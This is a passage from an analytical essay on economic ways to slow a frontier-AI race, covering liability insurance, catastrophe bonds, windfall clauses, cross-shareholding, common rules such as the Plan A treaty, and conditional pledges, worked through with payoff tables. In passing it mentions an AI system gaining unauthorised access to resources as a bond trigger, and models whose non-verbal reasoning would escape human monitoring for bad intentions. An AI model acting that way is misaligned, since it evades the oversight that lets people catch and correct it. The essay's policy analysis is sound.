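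A lack of data makes the problem worse. Insurers normally estimate future losses from past ones, but there has been no AI catastrophe, and models change so fast that last year's claims may be of little use in predicting losses from this year's systems. Some of the most capable models are also available only to selected users, which leaves insurers unable to evaluate frontier models properly, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that CSIS cites.

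Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company but completed the research before joining it, accepts that success is far from guaranteed. The reply to the data problem is that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply, which they could not do with a nuclear reactor. Even without such tests, by the 1970s nuclear insurers were estimating one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. The insurers' accuracy is encouraging, but reactor designs changed much more slowly than AI models do.

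Trout also argues that even crudely priced insurance can help. A premium based only on a lab's size doesn't reward it for better safeguards, but still makes rapid expansion more expensive. In that respect it resembles a tax on compute, and it is similarly unclear whether labs would respond by cutting safety work. Trout notes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have settled on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication.

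The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents, and Trout wants more transparency and shared incident data. Trout adds that even sceptics accept that a dedicated insurer with a lot to lose can reduce risk, as in nuclear power. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger against an ordinary market, in which many insurers compete for the same customers, than against a single specialised insurer, although a monopoly could become complacent.

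### Pools, bonds and public money

Shipowners faced a similar insurance problem in the 19th century. Ordinary insurers did not want to cover shipowners' growing liabilities to crews, passengers and other ships, so in 1855 the owners began to form mutual clubs. The 12 clubs in today's main group cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026). A club shares any claim above $10 million with the other clubs, and together they buy further insurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion.

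Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that sell or use AI systems above a certain scale, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year, would have to join. Compulsory membership prevents adverse selection, in which mostly risky firms buy insurance. Contributions would rise with the scale of use and fall with good safety practices, which would reduce how much careful members subsidise careless ones. Victims could claim without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from members that had broken its rules.

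Each pool would pay claims of up to $50 million itself, share losses between $50 million and $500 million with the other pools, and buy outside insurance for anything larger. These amounts suit harm from a biased hiring system or a faulty medical tool better than a disaster caused by a frontier lab.

Such pools work well only if their members don't all suffer losses at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 billion. If their losses are independent, a pool of $4 billion, or $40 million per firm, would run short only about once in 300 years. If the firms all use the same model and a fault in it would hit everyone, the average loss is the same, but a bad year costs $100 billion. Each firm would then need $1 billion to cover its own loss, so pooling would achieve nothing. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80 percent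 of deployments, so the second case is a serious possibility.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from outside the industry before a disaster happens, so nobody has to collect it from bankrupt labs afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how an AI version would work. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the lab pays them an annual return. If a specified disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes towards the damages and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond matures.

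This protection is expensive. The AI Frontiers article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, for a total return of 10 to 14 percent. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even $500 million is only 0.05 percent of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. Investors might also demand a higher return than the article assumes, because an AI catastrophe would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares.

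A lab's annual payment could depend on an independent safety index, so that careful labs pay less. The incentive to be careful also depends on what triggers the payout. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but the event would be harder to define. Paying out once losses across the whole industry pass a threshold avoids arguments over who was responsible but weakens each lab's reason to be careful.

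Some of the bond's supporters hope its price would show how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because the labs know much more than investors and somebody would still have to pay for a careful risk assessment. They note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

The largest losses would therefore probably fall on governments. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop that would cover catastrophic AI losses above a certain level. Labs and their insurers would pay first, then an industry fund, then the government. CSIS prefers this structure to the American backstop for terrorism insurance, which Trout and colleagues describe as a subsidy that appears to have encouraged moral hazard.

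CSIS proposes introducing the backstop only after an incident database is built, since the government would otherwise have to guess the right amounts. The law would also need to define exactly which events qualify. Merck, a drug company, spent years fighting insurers over whether their war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack. They settled the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, in 2024.

An AI catastrophe could be harder to define than a nuclear one. CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens at a known site under a single regulator. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in many places, and the law would have to divide the first layers of payment among the lab, the cloud provider and the businesses that used the model.

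CSIS argues that a government backstop would cost nothing if the disaster never came. The government would pay out nothing in that case, but its promise could still make labs and insurers worry less about the largest losses. Trout and colleagues reply that governments already carry this risk, because they would find it hard to refuse help after a catastrophe. A formal promise at least lets a government charge for its protection and set security requirements in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of frontier models, which no private tester could produce. It has to set its fee and requirements before a disaster, because a bankrupt lab would have nothing left to offer in exchange for help.

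## Sharing the prize for finishing first

Splitting the safety bill doesn't make up for the customers a lab may lose by being careful. With equally split bills, a lab in the two-lab example gets 4 − 3 = 1 by adopting alone. If it also loses 3 in market position to its rival, it gets 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, while the rival gets 4 − 3 + 3 = 4. These are the same payoffs as when each lab paid its own bill, so again neither adopts.

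The rival could hand back a fraction f of the 3 it gained. The lab that adopts alone would then get −2 + 3f, so it avoids a loss only if f is at least two-thirds.

| What the labs do | Bills split, nothing handed back | Bills split, two-thirds handed back |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A adopts | −2, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Only B adopts | 4, −2 | 2, 0 |
| Both adopt | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

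If the rival has to return slightly more than two-thirds, adopting is the better choice whatever the other lab does.

In practice, the labs would argue about the 3. A customer who left may have wanted a less restricted model, a lower price or better software, and the rival has an incentive to say it was the price. Profits and stock are easier to measure, so labs could agree to share some of those instead.

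### How much the prize adds to the race

Gan's model of three racing labs gives a sense of how large the positional cost could be. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability, although it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Each lab tries to maximise

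chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving later × (B + Π × chance of winning).

B is the value of a company that loses the race, and Π is the extra value of winning it. In the main calibration, Π is three times B. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Gan then works out how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. This hurdle is

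N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (one half). For three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, meaning the extra month must lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083.

| Part of the hurdle | Percent a month | Reason |
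|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Later profits are worth less |
| Hazard externality | 0.5 | Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds |
| Contest | 7.5 | A head start takes chances of winning from rivals |

If a rule set the same pace for all three labs, only the 0.25 would remain. One of them would win the prize at any common speed, so the group gains nothing from racing for it.

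The 7.5 comes from an assumed scenario, not from data on real companies. Gan borrowed the scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, labs at full speed finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumed that these labs put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make racing labs do so. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 needed to produce that split, and Gan's method attributes the rest to the contest.

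The contest's share of the risk also depends on how one calculates it:

| Forces at work | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes about 91 percent of the gap between a 75 and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only about 39 percent. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. If a lab ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates, that danger must be three times as large before the lab will give up any gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when done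 first and 20 percent when done second, so sharing the prize would achieve less.

Labs still compete to finish first when safety spending is compulsory. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs increased capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending.

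Reducing the prize did slightly more. With safety spending back at 5 percent, Gan cut the prize's share of the total stakes from one half to one quarter. Capability research fell to about 8 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe fell to 48.7 percent. The labs could achieve the same change by agreeing to split half of the prize equally, whoever wins. If they split all of it, the contest would disappear and the risk would be 12 percent.

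Labs could also share the lead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan found that they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But a short delay before publication would restore part of the head start, and labs might keep their best work private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the labs published, a possibility Gan's model leaves out.

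### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing the prize sends the money to the public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *windfall clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked it out in detail. A company that signs the clause promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest 1 percent of gross world product, the output of the entire world economy, as the point where a windfall begins. Their illustrative rates work like tax brackets:

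| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion, would donate about $488 billion, or roughly 10 percent of its profit. The promise is cheap for a company that will probably never earn that much. For a company with a 1 percent chance of doing so by 2060, they estimate that the expected cost has a present value of about $650 million in 2010 dollars.

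O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the wealth from AI and help people who lose their jobs. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether the clause could also make the race safer. They added the clause to a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

In that model, each firm has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each losing firm gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. An enmity of 0.5 means that a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

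Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its only rival's, both firms know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the rival, compared with 0.5 for losing, so it would cut corners and overtake. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at

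safety = lead / enmity = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

At that level, the rival gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or loses, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

Under the Windfall Clause, the winner donates a fraction τ of the prize. Firms may care about what the donation achieves, so Bova and colleagues also include a "donation enmity" d. If d is 0.2, donating the whole prize is 20 percent as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies ordinary enmity by

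(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d).

If τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 28 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, and the rival's from 0.2 to about 0.47, so both have a reason to sign.

Pledging the whole prize removes the reason to race. In their main case, with two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, Bova and colleagues found that both would prefer such a pledge to no clause if d is at most about 0.4. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the average chance of disaster under their formulas is 45 percent instead of 23 percent, and the firms would pledge the whole prize even at a d of 0.67.

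Firms often have an even stronger reason to sign after they learn who is ahead. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a pledge of about 65 percent is enough for full safety and raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.87. But a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can already be fully safe without a pledge, so signing would only cost it money, and it may be too late to get its signature.

These results assume that every competitor signs, the winner pays, the firms can divide the prize, and a disaster hurts all of them equally. They also depend heavily on firms valuing donations. A limit of 0.4 means a firm must get at least 60 percent as much satisfaction from giving the prize away as from keeping it. A firm that cares only about its own profit has a d of 1, so the clause multiplies its enmity by 1 and makes no difference to safety.

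### Paying rivals and paying the public

A rival values money that it receives itself. Suppose the winner in the same two-firm model gives a third of the prize to the loser and keeps two-thirds. Because the loser's enmity is 0.5, it values the winner's two-thirds at half, or one-third of the prize. Added to the third it receives, this gives the loser a 

total value of two-thirds, the same as the winner keeps. Neither firm then gains from winning, so the leader can choose full safety. Sharing the prize can work even if both firms are completely selfish.

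Gan's formula lets us compare several arrangements. The hurdles below assume that all three labs follow the same rule and that each cares only about what it keeps.

| Arrangement | Hurdle for one more month of delay |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 8.3% |
| The labs divide half of the prize equally | 4.5% |
| The winner gives half of the prize to the public | 5.8% |
| Every lab gives the public 5 percent of its stock | 8.3% |

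A donation by the winner helps in Gan's model, even though the Windfall Clause is useless in Bova and colleagues' model when firms are selfish. In Gan's model, a losing lab still has its own business, so the winner's donation narrows the gap between their payoffs. In Bova and colleagues' model, the loser's entire payoff depends on what the winner does with the prize, so a donation that no firm values shrinks both payoffs by the same proportion.

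Giving away a fixed share of every lab's stock doesn't change the ratio between what a lab is worth if it wins and what it is worth if it loses. If winning would make a lab worth four times as much, that is still true after both values shrink by 5 percent.

Anthropic's recent pledge is largely of this kind. On 18 October 2026 it said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund if stockholders approve, Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The fund could support non-profits, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI. The company's founders have separately promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and Anthropic matches some employees' donations of stock, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund*. Anthropic says roughly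 20 percent of its shares will serve public purposes in total.

The pledge can also grow with the company's value. At the board's discretion, the fund would get another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise above a baseline that Anthropic has yet to disclose. If winning quadrupled a lab's value and the 50 percent rises compounded, the winner would give up 11 percent of its stock, while a loser would give up 5 percent. If all three labs in Gan's model did this, the hurdle would fall from 8.3 to about 7.9 percent, so the fund would do little to slow a race, though it may do a lot of good in other ways.

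Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with Anthropic, responded by promising one SpaceX share to every child in America. The National valued the gift at about $10.7 billion. Because the number of shares is fixed, the gift is also the same percentage of the company whether SpaceX wins or loses.

Public payments could even make winning more attractive to the people in charge. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a chief executive might in practice decide which causes receive the money. Without the clause, a founder who owns 10 percent of a company gets 10 percent of the profit. If half of the profit goes to good causes, the founder gets 5 percent but may control how the company spends another 50 percent. An executive with strong political views might prefer that, and might be especially keen to stop a rival with opposite views from controlling such a sum.

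O'Keefe and colleagues' plans involve outside distributors, which should weaken this effect. Anthropic's fund would be a wholly owned company, although Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political contributions and plans to publish more details of its governance. The incentive to race would be weaker if all the labs chose the same beneficiaries in advance and gave an independent body control of the money.

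### Owning part of a rival

Under cross-shareholding, rival companies own stock in each other, so each gains when the other does well. In the two-lab example, suppose each lab receives a third of the other's gains and losses. A lab that adopts alone then gets two-thirds of −2 and one-third of 4, or 0. A lab that holds off while its rival adopts gets two-thirds of 4 and one-third of −2, or 2, which is no better than if both adopt. Any holding larger than a third makes adopting the better choice.

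With three labs in Gan's model, each would need to own a sixth of each rival to match the effect of dividing half the prize. The labs could trade the shares before anyone knows who will win, so the arrangement wouldn't depend on the winner keeping a promise. But it would change behaviour only if managers cared about the whole portfolio, and an executive whose bonus depends on beating the other labs would still want to beat them.

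Some labs already have a stake in a rival's success. Google and Amazon announced billion-dollar investments in Anthropic in the autumn of 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Google develops its own frontier models, so its stake reduces what it would lose if Anthropic finished first. The investment doesn't give Anthropic a share of Google's gains, so it doesn't reduce Anthropic's loss if Google finishes first.

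### Pooling profits or resources

Full profit pooling is like cross-shareholding taken to its limit. If the two labs pool all their gains and losses and split the total equally, a lab gets 1 if it adopts alone and 2 if both adopt. Each lab therefore adopts regardless of what the other does. But a lab keeps only half of every extra dollar it earns, so it has less reason to work hard or control its costs.

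*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes pooling inputs instead of profits. A broker would let labs combine their compute and data for a fee. Pooling could speed up AI development, so the broker would set the fee to cover the additional risk of catastrophe. In the paper's model, labs prefer the broker to a private deal because negotiating and verifying their own agreement would be expensive. A lab that bypassed the broker would also risk exclusion from future deals.

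The proposal works only if someone can price the added risk and if it starts before AI progress becomes too fast. Labs that share compute may still compete for the final prize.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to adopt safety controls and audits. It is the labs' main joint commitment so far, and it doesn't include profit-sharing.

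### Promising to help the leader

A lab could also promise to leave the race if a rival gets close to winning. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is AI that can match people across a wide range of work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI also said in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI.

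The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows why this might help. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second lab and 0.6 ahead of the third, with an enmity of 0.5. If the second lab drops out, the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 1 without fear of the third. The second lab's payoff then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even if the leader pays it nothing.

But the promise fails the compliance condition. Once the leader has slowed down, the second lab could re-enter the race with a safety level just under 0.8 and win. Its payoff would be almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for staying out. A share of the leader's profits would make staying out more attractive.

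OpenAI's promise also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough to success and shared its values. Every leading lab says it cares about safety, so a lab that wants to keep racing can always argue that the leader is not careful enough. OpenAI is still competing with the other leading labs.

### Making the winner pay

Any deal to share the prize becomes more tempting to break as the prize grows. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company earning windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and could hire the best lawyers, search for loopholes, or try to bribe or threaten officials. They suggest counting subsidiaries' profits and giving the recipients part ownership of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court.

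*The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, argues that breaking the promise would usually be cheaper than keeping it. In the $5 trillion example, the company owes $488 billion for the year. If it refuses to pay and has a 30 percent chance of losing in court, its expected payment is about $146 billion plus legal fees. Claimants could also struggle to win the full amount, because a judge might find future profits too speculative to count towards damages if the company broke the agreement before the windfall arrived.

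English courts can sometimes order a company to do what it promised instead of paying damages, but not if the promise was purely a gift or if the order would break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A company could therefore sell its technology to an outsider before the profits arrive. The analysis recommends that the company promise shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to enforce the transfer of something unique. It covers only English law, though other common-law countries have broadly similar rules.

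### Investment, innovation and collusion

A company that has promised away part of its winnings may find it harder to raise money. Investors might back a rival that hasn't signed, and the least public-spirited lab could then win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the donations in stock and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. Bova and colleagues avoid the problem by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, but then any one lab can block the deal.

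Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to innovate. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that their clause affects only extremely unlikely levels of profit, and that a signatory would always keep at least half of each additional dollar. To someone worried about an AI race, weakening the incentive to be first is the purpose of the deal. A good agreement would share only the prize for finishing first and leave the ordinary rewards for useful products alone, but a company's accounts don't separate the two.

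Payments between rivals carry a risk of collusion. Labs that share profits have less reason to undercut each other's prices, so customers could end up paying for the reduction in risk. According to the essay on chief executives, paying the windfall to investors in all AGI companies might reduce racing but would probably violate antitrust law. Gan notes that American authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and safety standards case by case. Gan would treat those differently from agreements on prices or output.

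Donations to the public are legally safer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's view that companies can work together on social responsibility without harming competition. Labs may therefore find it easier to agree on donations, although these do less to slow the race.

### Power that nobody can divide

Besides money, the winner might gain political influence, military power or control over how people use the most capable AI. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their clause would distribute the profits from AI but not the control of it. In Gan's model, if half of the prize were power and the labs shared the rest equally, they would still face a 48.7 percent chance of catastrophe, because each would race for the half it couldn't share.

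Joint control is one alternative, but the parties would have to agree on what the AI should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on how it should behave, each may prefer to build its own, and the resulting race leaves both with less time for safety.

Better engineering might make joint control easier. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests designing systems that account for several users' beliefs and values at once. A company that can help steer the winning system has less reason to build its own first. ARCHES also warns that companies could use shared control to collude, so governments would need to be able to oversee the arrangement.

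## Binding everyone at once: common rules and conditional commitments

Labs that can't divide the prize can still agree to a common rule, which is a limit or duty that binds every competitor at the same time. Like the European Union's lead-free solder requirement, a common rule removes much of the positional cost without any payment between competitors.

Take the two-lab example again. The safety measure costs 6, each adoption is worth 4 to each lab, and a lab that adopts alone loses 3 in market position to its rival. If each lab pays its own bill, the results are:

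| What the labs do | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Only A adopts | −5 | 7 |
| Only B adopts | 7 | −5 |
| Both adopt | 2 | 2 |

If a law requires both labs to adopt the measure, neither has an edge over the other, so the loss of 3 disappears and each lab gets 2. Each still pays 6 for the measure.

The positional cost makes cheating more tempting. A lab that secretly skips the measure gets 7 instead of 2, so the penalty would have to be above 5 to deter it, even if cheats were always caught. If inspectors catch only half of cheats, the penalty would have to be above 10. Without the competition for customers, a penalty above 2 would be enough if cheats were always caught.

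Some labs may also need a payment before they support the rule. If each adoption were worth only 2.5 to B, B would get 5 − 6 = −1 under the rule and would lobby against it. A could pay B 1.5 to support the rule, which would leave each lab 0.5 ahead.

### One lab's restraint and everyone's

Gan used the model of three racing labs to compare a limit that one lab accepts alone with the same limit on all three. Without any limit, each lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

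| Limit on capability research | Rivals' research if one lab accepts the limit alone | Chance of catastrophe, one lab | Chance of catastrophe, all three | Share of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of compute | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one lab almost stops, its rivals slow down somewhat. But by Gan's formulas, that lab would arrive about four years after the other two, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent. A common rule that delayed all three labs by just one year would reduce the risk more, to 47 percent.

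Rivals may not slow down in response, either. When one of three labs shows a little restraint, the other two slow down only if winning adds more than three times the value of a losing company. If winning adds less, they speed up.

Gan also found that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule. At the agreed pace, one more month of delay removes only about 0.25 percent of hazard, while a lab choosing for itself would delay another month only if that removed about 8.3 percent (the racing hurdle from the previous section). Each lab would therefore gain by going faster, so somebody has to enforce the rule. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the gap between 57 and 6 percent is large enough that the direction of the result seems more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

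### What the rule could limit

In August 2026 AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that scenario, suggested several rules that the US government could impose on all American labs. Its *How to pace the US frontier* lists them roughly in order of difficulty.

| Rule | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute must serve outside customers | Simple to enforce | Labs could stockpile data for later training |
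| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Applies equally to every lab | Gains most of the extra time early, when it matters less |
| Older models only | Labs may automate AI research only with models at least nine months old | Slows progress most when it is fastest | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | No more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Rewards real safeguards | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

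Requiring labs to publish their safety research discourages them from passing off capability work as safety work, because a lab that did so would pay for all of the work and its competitors would get the findings free. An auditor then only has to check that the lab has published its work. Too much openness could make labs avoid testing their best models, since they might fear that the code would leak. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, allowing some exceptions, and raising the share if the arrangement works.

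A risk cap would encourage labs to cooperate in a different way. Normally, a lab that switched to a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient would fall behind. Under a cap, switching would lower the lab's assessed risk and let it keep working, so all the labs would have a reason to switch together. But a cap of 1 percent a month is extremely lenient by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A government could also use the assessors to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share of compute.

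An American rule would not bind Chinese labs. AI Futures Project estimates that these labs are four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, partly because they learn from American models. The United States could therefore use a domestic rule for a limited time without losing its lead. Over a longer period, it would lose ground to China, as a lab that acts alone loses ground to its rivals.

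### Plan A and the payable safety tax

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal to address this problem. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each country can check how the other is using its data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together at the same rate.

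The plan gives less weight to the length of the delay than to how large a safety tax the parties can bear during it. Its main example is how models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which people can monitor for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasons in strings of numbers might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. If one lab gave up this method on its own, it could lose to a lab that used it. Under a verified deal, all the parties can ban the method and make up for the lost efficiency with more compute.

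Suppose the readable method needs ten times as much compute for the same performance. If two labs with 100 units of compute each both switched to it, their performance would fall to what 10 units used to provide, but neither would fall behind the other, so there would be no positional cost. To regain their old performance with models that people can still monitor, each lab would have to buy 900 more units of compute.

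The extra compute is also dangerous if the deal collapses. Both labs could then apply 1,000 units to the efficient, unsafe method and advance much faster than if they had never made the deal. This weakness is serious because a supplement to Plan A estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or significantly degrades within ten years. The proposed remedy is to make the compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could easily defend them. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its own data centres before the other side could seize them.

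Plan A also requires labs to publish almost all their AI research, including architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, although data centres that serve customers would stay private (80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). This openness would weaken the race for better algorithms, but it would also encourage labs to free-ride on each other's safety research. If a safety finding costs 10 to produce and is worth 6 to each of three labs, it is worth 18 in total, but each lab would rather wait for another to pay for it.

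The paper proposes large alignment subsidies to prevent this free-riding. In the example, any subsidy above 4 makes the research worthwhile for the lab that does it. The paper also suggests a kind of patent that would let a lab with a new safety technique deploy more capable models than its rivals for a while. The patent would cost taxpayers nothing, but it would bring back a reward for finishing first, and labs might exaggerate what their techniques could do.

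### Objections to Plan A

The most damaging criticism is that Plan A doesn't explain how the two countries would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten each other and shout until they agree. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and that they would be especially reluctant to sign one that let a rival cripple their economy if talks failed.

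One of the plan's authors replied that openness plus improvised bargaining would still improve on the current situation, and invited critics to suggest something better. That may be true once a deal exists, but it doesn't help much in getting one signed, because how much each country gives up depends on the level of the capability ceiling, which neither will know in advance.

The essay also casts doubt on whether China would want such an invasive deal. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else, and may not believe it is about to lose. The author answered that whichever side is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. Negotiating would be hardest while both sides expected to win.

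A third objection concerns privacy. Inspectors would have physical access to the data centres that run most of the world's AI. The plan guarantees that providers will keep no record of users' conversations, but only for a tiny fraction of that computing. The author said that the plan would still work if much more of the computing were private, and that surveillance could be even worse without a deal.

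According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI policy writer Séb Krier called the plan's vision an "administrative utopia". The response accepts that the plan gives governments a larger role, but points out that it includes several cap-and-trade schemes. In such a scheme, a government limits the total amount of an activity, issues permits for it and lets companies trade them. A lab that can cut back cheaply sells permits to one that can't, so the buyer helps pay for the seller's restraint.

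### Pledges that take effect only if enough labs sign

Labs that don't want to wait for a law or a treaty can make their promises conditional on each other. The simplest version is a threshold pledge:

1. An organiser writes down what each signatory must do, how many signatures the pledge needs, and a deadline.
2. Each lab decides whether to sign. If the pledge involves money, it also pays a deposit.
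3. If enough labs sign, the pledge binds all of them. Otherwise it lapses and the organiser refunds the deposits.

Suppose five labs can each adopt a safety measure at a cost of 6, and each adoption is worth 2 to every lab. A lab that adopts alone gets 2 − 6 = −4. If all five adopt, each gets 10 − 6 = 4. The table shows what one lab gets by signing or refusing, depending on how many of the other four sign.

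| Other labs that sign | Five signatures needed: sign / refuse | Four signatures needed: sign / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 4 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 8 |

When the pledge needs all five signatures, a lab never does worse by signing than by refusing, and no lab can end up paying alone, but any one lab can block the pledge. Lowering the requirement to four removes this veto but creates a free-rider problem, because a lab that expects the other four to sign gets 8 by staying out and 4 by joining.

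Competition for customers makes a partial pledge even harder. If the lab that stays out takes business worth 3 from each of the four signatories, each signatory's gain falls from 2 to −1, and the pledge is no longer worth signing. A pledge to slow down therefore needs to include every serious competitor, while a pledge to fund research can succeed without some of them.

Even the five-signature version can fail if each lab expects another to refuse, because signing then brings 0, the same as refusing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract solves this by paying a bonus to everyone who signed if the pledge falls short. With a bonus of 1, a lab that signs gets 1 if the pledge fails and 4 if it succeeds, compared with 0 for refusing. Signing is now the better choice whatever the others do, so all five should sign, and the organiser then pays no bonuses.

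The organiser can still lose money if one lab refuses on principle, because the other four can sign, collect their bonuses and carry on as before. Anyone who had offered this contract to the leading labs in September 2026 might well have lost money, since Mark Zuckerberg rejected the call for a joint slowdown. The bonus also does nothing about the free-rider problem in the four-signature version, where a lab still gets 8 by letting the others sign.

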